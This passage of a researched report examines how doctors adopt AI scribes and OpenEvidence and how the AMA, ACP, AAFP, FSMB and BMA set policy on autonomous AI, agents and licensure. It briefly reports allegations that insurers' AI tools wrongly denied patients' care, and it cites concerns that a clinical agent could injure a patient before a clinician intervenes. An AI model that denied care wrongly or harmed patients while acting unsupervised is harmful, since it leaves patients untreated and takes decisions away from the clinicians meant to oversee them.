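The Cleveland figure excludes everyone who gave up early, whereas the Vanderbilt figure includes people who never started. The total number of users can also hide light use. *Beyond human ears* cites a health system where over 7,000 physicians used scribes in more than 2.5 million encounters over 14 months, an average of about 25 encounters per doctor per month, or roughly one per working day.

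*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of time savings, followed 8,581 clinicians at five US academic centres. It compared changes in working time between the 1,809 who got an AI scribe, mostly by opting in, and the rest. For every eight hours of scheduled patients, clinicians with a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation but only 13 fewer minutes in the record system overall. They may have spent some of the time they saved on messages and test results. Their after-hours work did not fall significantly.

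Clinicians who used the AI scribe in at least half their visits saved 27 minutes of documentation time. Rotenstein and colleagues state that only about 32% of adopters used it that much, but they counted 452 adopters with no usage data as light users. Without those adopters, the share was 43%.

These savings are far smaller than the 69% that *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports from simulated consultations. Other figures from real clinics are also modest. In Singapore, Tan and Heng had observers time 169 consultations by nine clinicians, and documentation time fell from 5.3 to 4.5 minutes per patient. The clinicians also spent more of the consultation looking at the patient (77% of the time, up from 70%), but they did not see patients any faster. Bruce (2026), in *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*, reports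 that after-hours work fell by up to 16.6%, with some groups gaining less. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, describes a study that found a modest time saving but also longer notes, which mean more reading.

Doctors report more time savings from AI scribes than their logged time reflects. At UCSF, 86.5% of surveyed users thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time. Adler-Milstein and colleagues found no significant association between the time doctors thought they had saved and the change in their logged time. A doctor whose logged time had not changed still had a 31% predicted chance of reporting a *significant* reduction. Doctors may feel they have saved time because they no longer have to remember the conversation until evening.

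The largest improvements in burnout come from studies without a control group. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of clinicians with burnout across six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. UCSF DoC-IT's *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout* reports a drop from 51% to 29% in a pilot at Mass General Brigham in Boston. The underlying paper, by You and colleagues (2025), used a different measure for Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, where the share of clinicians who said their documentation practice was good for their well-being rose from 1.6% to 32.3%. But only 22% of the Boston users and 11% of the Emory users answered their final surveys, according to Harvard Gazette's *Physicians embrace AI note taking technology*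 (2025). The surveys may have underrepresented clinicians who had stopped using the scribe, since they had little reason to respond.

*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, which pools the studies, concludes that burnout might not improve if another hospital introduced an AI scribe. The two randomised trials make some benefit likely, though its size is uncertain.

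### Who stops, and what keeps the others going

Derksen and colleagues surveyed 598 British GPs. Of these, 40% were using an AI scribe and another 23% had used one and stopped. The sample was younger and more male than the GP workforce, and weighting the answers to correct for this raised the estimate of current use to 43%.

Of the 136 who had stopped using scribes, only 13 gave lack of benefit as a reason, and only eight said they would not use one again. The most common reasons were lack of support from the practice (32%) and worries about legal liability (28%). In June 2025 NHS England had written to GPs telling them not to use scribes that failed its data and safety standards, and that liability lay with the user or the practice. Only 12 of the 136 gave an official request as a reason for stopping.

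Vanderbilt clinicians who had stopped using the AI scribe, or used it only sometimes, told Wright and colleagues that its drafts were wordy or wrong, or took longer to edit than writing a note themselves. Some thought it worked poorly for patients with several complex problems. Others had never started using it because they had Android phones, which the app did not support.

These accounts suggest what predicts uptake:

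- **Time saved.** Doctors who were slow at documentation gained most at UCSF. A doctor who already writes quick notes from a template has little to gain, and some at Vanderbilt declined the scribe for that reason.
- **Fit with the record system.** Among British GPs, 55% of current users had a scribe built into their computer system, compared with 28% of past users. But integration can't rescue a poor product. In an English pilot, *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* found that clinicians who knew a stand-alone scribe generally preferred it to the integrated one, whose templates were hard to change.
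- **Training.** The Cleveland Clinic made training compulsory and gave department heads a dashboard of who had completed it. Vanderbilt made it optional, and its 15 webinars and customisation sessions drew 25 people in all. Cleveland's higher uptake may owe something to this, but its scribe had also been available for over a year when Merlino and colleagues reported, against eleven weeks at Vanderbilt.
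- **Employer purchase.** 26% of current British users had a scribe that their practice had commissioned, compared with 13% of past users.
- **Colleagues.** A colleague's recommendation was the main reason British GPs chose a particular scribe. Past users cited it slightly more often (70%) than current users (63%), so it seems to persuade doctors to try a scribe more than to keep it.

Employers can pay for AI scribes partly by cutting back on human ones. UW Health reduced the number of clinicians with a remote human scribe from 250 to 35, which Afshar and Baumann say saved $4.4 million. Vanderbilt covered about 40% of its costs in a similar way, and in both rollouts the jobs at risk were those of human scribes rather than doctors.

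### OpenEvidence and its user counts

OpenEvidence answers doctors' clinical questions, such as which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys. The software retrieves material from a curated set of medical sources, and a language model writes an answer with citations. OpenEvidence is free to verified clinicians, so doctors don't need their employers to buy it.

OpenEvidence's claims about its reach vary. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review, cites the company's statement that over 40% of US physicians, about 400,000, consult it *daily*. In May 2026, company representatives told NBC News that about 650,000, or almost two-thirds, *actively use* it (quoted in Currier, 2026). The Massachusetts Medical Society's *MMS Corporate Supporter* page describes it as "actively used daily, on average, by the majority of physicians", but that page advertises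 a sponsor, so it isn't independent confirmation. DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment* notes that no published method defines "daily use".

AJMC (2026) repeats another company figure, 27 million clinical encounters in April 2026. If US doctors accounted for all of them, the 650,000 US users would have averaged about 42 each that month, or two per working day. Including the 1.2 million users the company claims abroad lowers the average to about 15 for the month.

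Independent measures are scarcer. In the AMA's early 2026 survey, 39% of doctors reported using any AI tool for research summaries. That is well below two-thirds, though some doctors may have started since, and occasional users may not have reported their use. DataDrivenMed cites a 2026 survey at one large academic centre in which 51.9% of hospitalists (doctors who treat inpatients) used OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence (2026) reports in a press release that doctors in a Stanford-Harvard study, who could consult any AI tool, chose OpenEvidence more often than all other outside chatbots combined. This suggests that those doctors preferred it to other tools, but it doesn't show how many doctors use any of them. OpenEvidence is very probably the leading product of its kind in the US, but nobody outside the company can check its user count.

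### Tools the employer did not supply

In the hospitalist survey, 66.7% of respondents used AI, so about 15% used only products other than OpenEvidence. Use of general chatbots such as ChatGPT is especially hard to measure. If a doctor pastes a case into one on her phone, the hospital's logs don't record it, and if her employer forbids it, she has a reason not to mention it in a survey. Blease's study of British GPs shows that some doctors use AI without waiting for permission, since few of the GPs had any encouragement from their employers.

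Doctors may also use AI scribes without approval. The GPs in Derksen's survey named 34 products, only a handful of which had proactively met NHS standards. One in five current users had picked a scribe independently after hearing about it, and 13% had followed advertisements on social media. When GPs choose scribes this way, the practice has no contract governing where the recordings go and may not know they exist.

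### What colleagues and patients think of a doctor who uses AI

Doctors may also hide their use of AI to protect their reputations. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* reports an experiment in which 276 practising clinicians each read one of three descriptions of a physician and rated the physician's clinical skill from 1 to 7. The physician who used no AI scored 5.93 on average, compared with 4.99 for one who used generative AI to verify a decision and 3.79 for one who used it as the main tool for the decision. Yet the same clinicians rated generative AI as somewhat useful for accuracy.

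Members of the public rate doctors slightly lower when told that they use AI. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 US adults rated a physician whose description either did not mention AI or said the physician used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. The average competence score was 3.85 without AI and between 3.58 and 3.71 with it, a drop of 4% to 7%. Trust, perceived empathy and willingness to book an appointment also fell. Ratings did not differ significantly among the three uses, so even doctors who used AI for paperwork were rated slightly lower.

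Patients who encounter an AI scribe in a real consultation seem to mind very little. In the Wisconsin trial, 99.92% of patients consented and 22 declined. None of the 39 patients Tan and Heng surveyed expressed discomfort, and 27 said the doctor had focused on them more. Consent rates may overstate approval because it is awkward to refuse one's own doctor. But patients in a consultation may also be more accepting than people who only read that a doctor uses AI, because they notice that the doctor has stopped typing.

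### Whether diagnostic advice spreads as easily

Doctors adopted AI scribes within about two years, with a measured saving of perhaps 15 minutes a day. US insurers pay for the visit and don't pay separately for writing the notes, so scribes take over work that earns doctors nothing extra. Doctors still approve every word. UCSF, Vanderbilt and the five centres in Rotenstein's study did not require doctors to see more patients in exchange for using scribes. Billing at those five centres rose by an estimated $167 per clinician per month. Even doctors who cared only about their income would have no reason to resist scribes, so the tools' popularity is not evidence against the charge of protectionism.

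Only 17% of doctors in the AMA's 2026 survey used AI to help with diagnosis, but 60% of OpenEvidence searches concern how to make clinical decisions, according to the NBC News report. Some doctors who wouldn't say that AI helps them diagnose may still ask it what to do next for a patient.

It may matter whether doctors choose to consult a tool, as they do when they have a question for OpenEvidence, or are interrupted by its alerts. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden* cites single studies in which sepsis alerts and software that marks suspicious findings on images increased clinicians' workload, but it rates the certainty of the evidence on such tools as very low. Doctors could reject these tools because of the extra work, even if they don't fear being replaced.

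Some doctors also use their AI scribes for clinical advice. Of the 216 current users who told Derksen and colleagues how they used the software, 20 went beyond its intended use and used it for clinical decisions, such as suggesting possible diagnoses or checking a treatment plan.

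## The American Medical Association's position on AI

Since 2018, the AMA has promoted software that assists doctors, and it has never opposed clinical AI as a whole. Most of what it has added to its position since then concerns software that might go beyond assisting them. Trustees and staff issue principles and frameworks between meetings of the AMA's House of Delegates, and the chief executive gives interviews. Some of these statements are stricter than others, and where they differ, the delegates' wording counts for more because the AMA's lobbyists must follow it.

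### Why the AMA says "augmented"

In June 2018, AMA delegates passed a policy on AI with five parts, which the association listed in a press release. The AMA would help set priorities for health care AI, involve practising doctors in its design and testing, and encourage training. It would promote tools that were clinically validated, transparent and reproducible, protected privacy, and did not worsen health disparities. It would also explore legal questions such as liability, and press for "appropriate professional and governmental oversight". None of the five parts required a doctor to approve what the software does.

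Jesse Ehrenfeld, then a member of the AMA's board, argued that doctors should stay involved because software combined with an "irreplaceable human clinician" could deliver care that "outperforms what either can do alone". Trials could support or refute that claim.

The term "augmented intelligence" came from a report by the AMA's trustees. According to O'Reilly, in *Health care AI holds promise, but physicians’ perspective needed*, experts cited in the report preferred it to "artificial intelligence" because these methods *should* enhance the decisions that patients and physicians make. The term therefore describes what the AMA wants from the software, not how it works. A program that reports diabetic eye disease without a specialist may use the same kind of machine learning as one that marks spots on a mammogram for a radiologist, but only the second clearly augments anyone. Both terms shorten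 to "AI", so few readers notice the choice, and the AMA doesn't always use its preferred term. It titled a November 2026 press release "Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor".

In 2019 delegates endorsed a second set of recommendations, which the AMA said would keep AI focused on better patient care, healthier populations, lower costs and doctors' professional satisfaction. Policy from that year also dealt with how insurers should cover and pay for AI. Gerald Harmon, a former chair of the board, warned that technology must not "get ahead of our humanity and creativity as physicians".

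### The report that delegates put off

When the AMA wrote these early policies, it assumed that AI meant medical devices and decision support. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the trustees decided the AMA needed more policy. In November 2023 they approved principles on oversight, disclosure, liability, privacy and insurers' use of AI, and in June 2024 they brought a report based on those principles to its House of Delegates.

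The Hospitalist describes an intense debate among the delegates over the report and two resolutions, one making "augmented intelligence" the preferred term and the other on insurers' use of AI to judge whether care is medically necessary. Most speakers liked the aims, but some asked what counted as an AI-powered service and whether every such tool needed guardrails. Christopher Libby, an emergency physician, doubted that doctors could tell patients when they used AI, because so much of it is built into their record systems without notice. He asked how many people in the room could identify when those systems used algorithms, and suggested demanding transparency from the companies instead. Steven Kroft, who edits a pathology journal, complained that the report ignored fake research papers, which language models make easier to write. The House postponed its decision to November.

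Some of these objections came from doctors who feared too many rules on software they already used, so these delegates were probably not trying to keep AI out of medicine. But the debate was mainly about tools that assist doctors, so it is little evidence of their views on autonomous AI.

In its reworked text, *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (November 2024), the AMA welcomed generative AI as a way to relieve doctors of inbox messages and requests to insurers. It was much warier of clinical uses, because a language model might give different answers to the same facts on different days, invent content or leak patient data. It also objected that chatbots such as ChatGPT fell outside the legal definition of a medical device, so the FDA did not check them before doctors used them. The AMA wanted more regulation on this point and has said so ever since.

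### Explanations and training

Kroft and Libby got much of what they wanted a year later. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) reports that delegates in June 2025 backed rules requiring researchers to disclose their use of generative AI. The delegates also called on organisations that develop or deploy health AI to label its output, disclose the algorithm's confidence level, and monitor the system for as long as it is in use. They said the safeguards should be proportionate to the harm the system could do.

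The most demanding part of the 2025 policy is that the AMA now expects clinical AI to be explainable, with rare and justified exceptions. An explanation counts only if a qualified human can interpret it and act on it. The AMA wants regulators, specialty societies or other independent bodies, rather than the developer, to judge whether a tool meets that standard. Developers may not use intellectual property as a reason to withhold an explanation from patients. Every tool needs data on safety and efficacy, whether or not it comes with an explanation.

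Few modern systems could easily meet this requirement. A deep learning image reader uses millions of numerical weights to produce its output, and a chatbot's stated reasons may not reflect how it produced its answer. Doctors also prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder based on trials, although nobody fully understands how it works, so it is fair to ask why software should need an explanation when a drug does not. The AMA partly accepts this argument by allowing unexplained tools that have good data. Its best reply is that doctors' oversight becomes a formality if they cannot see why the software recommends something, because they cannot tell when to overrule it.

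In October 2025 the AMA founded a Center for Digital Health and AI "to put physicians at the center of shaping, guiding, and implementing" medical technology (announcement quoted in Medical Economics, 2025). The following month it adopted a training policy, under which it will write model learning objectives and teaching materials for medical schools and seek funding for teaching staff. Such training was needed, as doctors reported having had little of it in the AMA's 2026 survey. In a statement to a Senate committee, also in November 2025, the AMA asked for physicians to be "full partners" from design to deployment (*AMA outlines 4 AI policy priorities*, Becker's Hospital Review). It also warned that fragmented or duplicative rules could slow adoption.

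### June 2026: autonomous AI on the doctor's team

Until 2026 the AMA wrote mostly about tools that a doctor uses. In June that year delegates set terms for software that acts with less supervision. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, gives the wording closely. The AMA will lobby for laws on AI in "autonomous or semiautonomous circumstances", which include diagnosis, prescribing and care management. Such tools must:

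- integrate with the physician-led team, and work at the direction of the treating physician;
- respect continuity of care, for example when a patient moves between services;
- have transparent, auditable data showing that they are safe and effective;
- come under suitable regulation, including rules on liability and documentation;
- comply with the AMA's other policies on AI.

In their text, the delegates assumed that autonomous AI tools will exist and listed what these tools must do. But the AMA's press release made the text sound like a ban on such tools, summarising the principle as AI serving "as an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker".

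The phrase "at the direction of the treating physician" could mean that a doctor approves each decision, or that a doctor orders the tool for a particular patient and then lets it run, as with an insulin pump. The second reading fits the text better, because under the first no tool could be autonomous and delegates would have had no need to write rules for autonomous tools. The second reading would also allow a good deal of software. Under either reading, the AMA would object to a service that a patient opens on a phone with no treating physician involved.

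The AMA already used the phrase "physician-led" when opposing independent practice by nurse practitioners and other professions. In June 2026 it gave software the same position, as part of a team led by a doctor. Delegates may have done so because they believe doctors coordinate care best, because they want to keep doctors in charge, or both.

On AI scribes, the AMA's House of Delegates "highly recommended" that doctors get training before using AI in the medical record, including training in the errors an AI-written note may contain, but it did not ask for a law. For decision support, such as software that suggests a treatment, the AMA will work with developers and regulators on standards for citing and grading the medical evidence behind each recommendation.

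Delegates also ordered a study of "emerging concepts" in the regulation and licensure of autonomous AI.

### Tasks that may change and responsibilities that may not

In August 2026 the AMA published a framework on the physician's role, written with the support of the Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit group that promotes digital health. The Society's *Defining the Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* describes five "enduring responsibilities", including preserving trust through human connection and exercising clinical judgment. *Physicians have 5 responsibilities that AI will not replace* (Medical Economics, 2026) presents the framework as a foundation for further work on education, payment and policy. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) quotes the framework's central idea, that individual tasks will evolve while the physician's responsibilities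 "remain remarkably stable".

In 2018, Ehrenfeld had defended the doctor's place by pointing to results, but the 2026 framework bases it on duties that would remain even if software became better at every separate task. The change was timely because an opinion article in *JAMA*, the AMA's journal, argued that same week that AI alone was or soon would be better than doctors at much of this work.

Comments by John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, were less careful than the framework. He asked Owens whether somebody with chest pain would really want to arrive at an emergency room and be "treated by an LLM" (large language model). Most people probably wouldn't, but in an emergency somebody also has to physically examine and treat the patient. The objection is much weaker for a repeat prescription or an adjustment to blood-pressure tablets.

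### The statement of six medical groups

On 29 September 2026, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, told a conference in Washington that AI could offer a second opinion "much better informed than any doctor in the country". According to Kennedy, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that doctors who diagnose or prescribe without first consulting AI are now committing malpractice. An OpenAI executive had made much the same claim at the conference, which OpenAI and Anthropic helped sponsor.

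The AMA and five other medical groups replied the next day, according to *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026). The others were the American Academy of Family Physicians, the American Academy of Pediatrics, the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists, the American College of Physicians and the American College of Surgeons. Without naming anyone, the groups rejected the claims that AI is "inherently" better informed than physicians and that physicians cannot be trusted to decide without consulting it first. They wrote that such claims "diminish physician expertise and risk undermining patients' trust", but they also praised AI's "tremendous potential".

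Kennedy argued that a patient's record can run to a thousand pages, which software can read but a doctor with six minutes cannot. The groups answered that physicians see patients in context, ask questions and take responsibility. Both could be right, since software may cover more of the record while a doctor can ask about and look for things nobody has written down. Neither side offered evidence on how often doctors or software reach the right answer, and the groups did not address doctors' lack of time. Their reply carried six signatures, but doctors in the AMA's 2026 survey split almost evenly on whether patients should get second opinions from AI.

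### Authority, the FDA and the physician's licence

Two weeks later the AMA turned to AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, such as ordering a blood test, reading the result and changing a dose. *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence* (Bruce, 2026) gives the main principle of the AMA's governance framework in its headline and summary. An agent that performs clinical functions needs supporting evidence and must keep performing well. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, reports that the AMA will assess agents with four questions, covering which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for what it does. One reason for caution, she writes, is that an agent can complete several steps and injure a patient before a clinician can intervene.

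The AMA had already asked for clinically validated tools in 2018, so the evidence requirement was not new, but "authority" was. In 2018 the AMA wanted software to support doctors' decisions, whereas in October 2026 it described how software might gain the standing to perform clinical work. At the end of that month, it published a companion framework on who should bear responsibility when AI fails. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) covers that framework.

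Also in October, the AMA proposed that the FDA adopt "risk-based oversight" of generative AI, meaning closer scrutiny where a mistake would do more harm. The FDA had considered a different approach in an August discussion paper, Owens reports: assessing devices that use generative AI in a similar way to how physicians are evaluated.

In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that AI cannot hold a licence as a physician. Its press release, *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, described a "clear line" between AI as a tool to support health care and the practice of medicine. Delegates had ordered a study of licensure five months earlier.

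### What the AMA welcomes, accepts and rejects

Sorted by use, the position at the end of 2026 comes to this:

| Use or claim | Position | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting notes, messages and requests to insurers | Welcomes | Recommends training before AI writes in the medical record |
| Summarising evidence and flagging high-risk patients | Welcomes | Wants sources, graded evidence and explanations |
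| Autonomous diagnosis, prescribing or care management | Accepts on conditions | Direction by the treating physician; auditable data; regulation |
| Agents that perform clinical functions | Accepts on conditions | Evidence, lasting performance and someone accountable |
| Insurers' software that informs a physician reviewer | Accepts on conditions | Disclosure and regular audits |
| Insurers' software in place of a physician reviewer | Rejects | None |
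| A physician's licence for AI | Rejects | None |
| The claim that doctors can't be trusted to decide without AI | Rejects | None |

The AMA rejects AI outright mainly where it would take over a physician's formal role. Autonomous care falls in the middle group, a more permissive position than most of the AMA's press releases convey. Littrell reports that Whyte told *Wired* he sees potential in the tools only within a care plan governed by a physician.

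### The dispute over insurers' AI

American insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must get the insurer's approval before treating a patient. Insurers increasingly use software to process these requests and the claims that follow. In its 2024 text the AMA cited ProPublica's reporting that tools used by the insurer Cigna had denied 300,000 claims in two months, after an average of 1.2 seconds of review each. It also cited lawsuits against UnitedHealthcare and Humana over the nH Predict model. The plaintiffs allege that the companies wrongly cut off care for elderly and disabled patients while knowing that 90% of the tool's denials were faulty. A court still has to test that figure. If it comes from denials that patients appealed, it overstates the error rate across all denials, since patients are more likely to appeal faulty ones.

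Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) cites an AMA survey in which 61% of physicians were concerned that AI-driven decisions were leading to more insurance denials. In the same survey, 75% said denials had risen over five years. This reported rise doesn't prove that AI is responsible, because insurers can also deny more by tightening their criteria.

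The AMA's position on insurers' use of AI has become stricter. In its earlier principles, the AMA urged that insurers' systems should not override clinical judgment or eliminate human review of individual circumstances. The June 2026 policy opposes autonomous or semiautonomous AI as a substitute for *physician* review in coverage decisions. It says that an insurer that uses AI in a denial should have to give the doctor and the patient the clinical logic, the evidence and the tool's version history. It also calls for an audit of the tool at least once a year and whenever the model, its training data or the relevant guidelines change materially.

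Some states have already passed laws on insurers' use of AI. California's Senate Bill 1120, which the California Medical Association sponsored, took effect in January 2025. It bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and reserves that decision for a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue. This is looser than the AMA's position, which requires a physician. Texas's Senate Bill 815, passed in 2025, bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make all or part of an adverse decision. But state laws have limited reach. Federal law largely shields employers that fund their own health plans from state insurance rules. It also governs Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older and disabled people at issue in the nH Predict lawsuits. The AMA therefore asks for federal rules as well.

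### One AI writes the appeal and another denies it

The AMA welcomes software that helps doctors appeal an insurer's refusal to pay but opposes software that insurers use to reject those appeals, so insurers could accuse it of a double standard. For example, if an insurer refuses to pay for a scan, the doctor's software might find the passages in the patient's chart that meet the insurer's criteria and draft an appeal, which the insurer's software might then reject.

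The rule that a physician must make the decision can justify both verdicts. The doctor reads, corrects and signs the draft, while nobody on the insurer's side has done the same. The AMA also accepts an insurer's physician using software to find the relevant guideline before deciding, subject to disclosure and audits. The same rule would count against a doctor whose software sent appeals that nobody had read. That case is plausible, since companies were already building generative tools for "responding to documentation requests" by June 2024, as the AMA's trustees noted in the report that delegates postponed.

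The AMA still asks more of insurers, since it does not demand a version history or an annual audit for the software that writes appeals. The difference in harm partly justifies this. A bad denial can leave a patient untreated, whereas a bad appeal usually costs the insurer money, though it may also get the patient a scan she doesn't need. An insurer would add that doctors often earn money from the treatment an appeal secures. The AMA's rule serves both patients and its members' income, so this case doesn't show which of them motivates the AMA.

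The AMA's June policy, taken literally, opposes software that approves a request without a physician, because an approval is a coverage decision. But instant approval harms neither the patient nor the doctor, and the AMA's complaints are all about denials. If the AMA would accept automatic approvals, then its working principle is that no machine should deny a patient care. That is a good principle, but it is narrower than requiring a physician to make every decision.

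Physician review can also be a formality, as when an insurer has a doctor look at each claim for 1.2 seconds. The same would be true if doctors signed batches of AI-written appeals without reading them. The AMA asks for "meaningful" oversight, but its proposed audits check the software against clinical guidelines and would not show how long anyone spent on a case.

### Can AI earn authority and never earn a licence?

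The October framework and the November policy seem to conflict. If clinical AI gains authority through evidence, then enough evidence should give it full authority, including a licence.

The AMA's best answer is that a licence and clinical authority are different things. A physician's licence covers the whole of medicine, imposes duties on the person who holds it, and can be revoked by a board. Evidence about software applies only to a particular version doing a particular task for particular patients, so a trial in which a program adjusts insulin well doesn't justify letting it treat pneumonia. Medicine already grants clinical authority without a licence. Implanted defibrillators, for example, shock a patient's heart automatically because trials showed that they save lives. Under the August framework, software may take over tasks as evidence accumulates, while a physician remains responsible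 for the patient.

This answer removes the contradiction but leaves a tension with the June policy, which requires autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician however good the evidence is. A trial might find that a program manages high blood pressure better alone than under a doctor's direction, because doctors keep overruling good advice. The program would then have earned authority to act alone under the October principle, but the June policy would still require a doctor to direct it. The AMA could reply that direction may be light, so that the doctor starts the program and then leaves it alone. That would preserve the benefit, but the doctor would do little more than authorize the treatment. Or the AMA could reply that somebody must be responsible for the patient, which is true, but a hospital or a company might also be able to take that responsibility.

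Whyte's argument for the AMA's position also makes it harder to defend. He told Owens that he did not regard "simply performing a diagnostic test" as practising medicine. If he is right, better test results do not entitle AI to a licence. But a company selling an autonomous diagnostic test could also quote him, because an activity that is not the practice of medicine should not need a physician's licence.

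The November policy would refuse AI a *physician's* licence, but that does not rule out a limited state permit for software to perform a few named tasks, much as states give optometrists a narrower licence than eye surgeons. The AMA's long record of fighting wider powers for optometrists suggests that it would resist such a permit, but its own principle that authority should be earned through evidence would be a strong argument for one. Whyte's wording was less final than the policy's headline. "As it is today," he said, "physicians have to be in the loop."

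## Positions of other medical bodies

The AMA would let software do clinical work under a doctor's direction but opposes licensing it as a physician. Other medical bodies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere also welcome AI as an aid to doctors. They disagree more about who should check the tools and who should be responsible for mistakes.

### Two American specialty societies

The American College of Physicians (ACP) has 163,000 members, mostly doctors of internal medicine. AI should support doctors' decisions without replacing them, according to the ACP's *In new position paper, recommendations are made* (2024). The ACP also says doctors must remain able to decide without AI in case it becomes unavailable (Medical Xpress, 2024). Maintaining this ability could use up some of the time AI saves, because a doctor who has relied on it for ten years can't relearn diagnosis during an afternoon's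 outage and would have to keep practising without it.

In August 2026 the ACP published an ethics paper with three guideposts for using AI. The ACP's press release (2026) lists them as "Rationality, Self-Governance, and Competence", but the paper's conclusion, which epocrates quotes, has "relationality" instead of "rationality". The paper's version makes more sense, since the ACP wants AI to support the relationship between patient and doctor.

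Under self-governance, hospitals and clinics would oversee their own AI, because the FDA still reviews few aspects of it. Psychiatric Times (2026) reports that the ACP wants this oversight to continue throughout the project, with patients on the teams and stricter disclosure rules where the clinical risk is higher. The ACP appeals to medicine's "societally granted privilege of self-regulation" and to a duty that "puts patient care above self-interest". People who suspect doctors of protectionism doubt that doctors live up to that duty. Under local governance, a hospital's doctors would help to judge software that might take over part of their work, and a few patients on the committee may do little to check them.

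The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP), with 128,300 members, doubts that every hospital and practice can check AI products for itself. Its *HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026), a letter to the US health department, supports faster adoption and praises AI scribes and software that summarises patients' records. But it points out that looser regulation leaves buyers to find out whether a product works. A large hospital has lawyers and computing staff to do this, while a small rural practice may have neither. The AAFP therefore asks for a national registry of clinical AI with standard performance data, and for product information in a uniform format like that used for drugs.

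The letter also identifies a problem with requiring evidence before use. Developers typically take six or seven months to release something new, while research takes 18 to 36 months. At that rate, a product could go through three to five rounds of development before a study of it is finished, and the results may describe software that nobody uses any more. Monitoring after release avoids some of this delay, and the AAFP wants guidance on it for the many tools that the FDA does not treat as medical devices.

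The AAFP has acted on its position mainly by lobbying and by working with developers. It created a Primary Care Innovation Network to connect developers with family doctors, and announced the network's first advisory committee in May (AAFP, 2026). *Primary Care in the AI Era* (Luetke-Stahlman, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) describes the AAFP's work as resting on the premise that physicians stay "firmly at the center of every clinical decision". Taken literally, this excludes autonomous software that the AMA would accept under certain conditions.

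### What licensing boards expect of doctors

US licensing boards regulate doctors and have no direct power over software, so the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards, focuses its AI policy on doctors. The FSMB's *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) states that a physician is "ultimately responsible" for using AI and should be accountable for any harm. Doctors should expect more scrutiny the more closely a tool's function resembles the practice of medicine.

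Under the policy of the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), a doctor who consults an AI tool must be able to justify what she does with its answer. If software recommends a brain scan for a patient with headaches and she orders it only for that reason, she may fall below the standard of care even if the scan finds a tumour. If she decides against the scan, she should write down why and be ready to defend the decision. A doctor who never opened the software has no recommendation to account for, so the policy gives cautious doctors a reason to avoid AI. However, the FSMB also warns that doctors who underrate AI may deny patients its benefits.

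The FSMB would allow "black box" software, whose workings are too complex for people to understand, but it expects the doctor to offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how the software reached its output. It's hard to see how she could do so honestly, but she could explain why the recommendation suits the patient, and a sensible board would probably accept that. The AMA puts more of this burden on developers by asking them to make their tools explainable.

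The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) told boards to avoid "over-regulation and regulatory overreach", and it proposed testing AI as an aid to the boards' own decisions. But its approach depends on there being a doctor to discipline, and with autonomous AI there may be none. The FSMB recognized this problem in 2024 and advised boards to examine how their states define the practice of medicine, so that they could keep overseeing those who provide care, "human or otherwise".

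By 2026 companies were testing those definitions. The FSMB's *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup on Regulation* (2026) describes a group that will focus on AI working with little or no direct physician supervision. The group will also examine regulatory sandboxes, which are time-limited waivers that let companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and will draft recommendations or model guidelines for boards. Without a licensed doctor, boards may have nobody to investigate, which gives them a reason unrelated to doctors' income to want one involved. Requiring a doctor would solve that problem, but so would a law giving boards power over the company.

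### The British Medical Association, as union and association

The British Medical Association (BMA) called a special meeting in September 2025 on the government's 10 Year Health Plan for England, according to the BMA's *SRM 2025* (2025). The plan relies heavily on digital technology. The BMA's *Resolution report of the SRM* (2025) records that delegates supported the responsible use of AI and told the BMA to advocate for it, particularly in primary care. They also demanded that the government not tie NHS funding to the use of AI, and that AI-generated records carry an alert notice.

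The same BMA meeting voted to support members who refuse to use AI software, though a clarification beside the vote limits this to "untried and untested" software. The resolution does not advise doctors to refuse. A GP who rejects an unproven triage program could expect the BMA's help in a dispute, but the resolution does not cover one who merely dislikes a well-tested AI scribe.

Delegates insisted that if the government imposes software with "no concurrent clinical input" (autonomous AI), it must accept responsibility and cover all penalties for missed diagnoses and misleading advice. Their example was My NHS GP, an advice service planned for the NHS App. They did not demand that the government abandon the service, which was surprisingly moderate, since a union intent on protecting its members' work would have had more reason to demand a ban. However, their demand could have some of the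 same effect, because a government that has to pay for every missed diagnosis might decide against the software.

The BMA's 2024 *Principles for Artificial Intelligence (AI) and its application in healthcare* more obviously reflects the association's role as a trade union. The BMA wants each AI system tested in real-world settings to make sure it improves job satisfaction as well as care. It also wants staff and patients to be able to opt out or dispute the software's decisions, and developers to be accountable.

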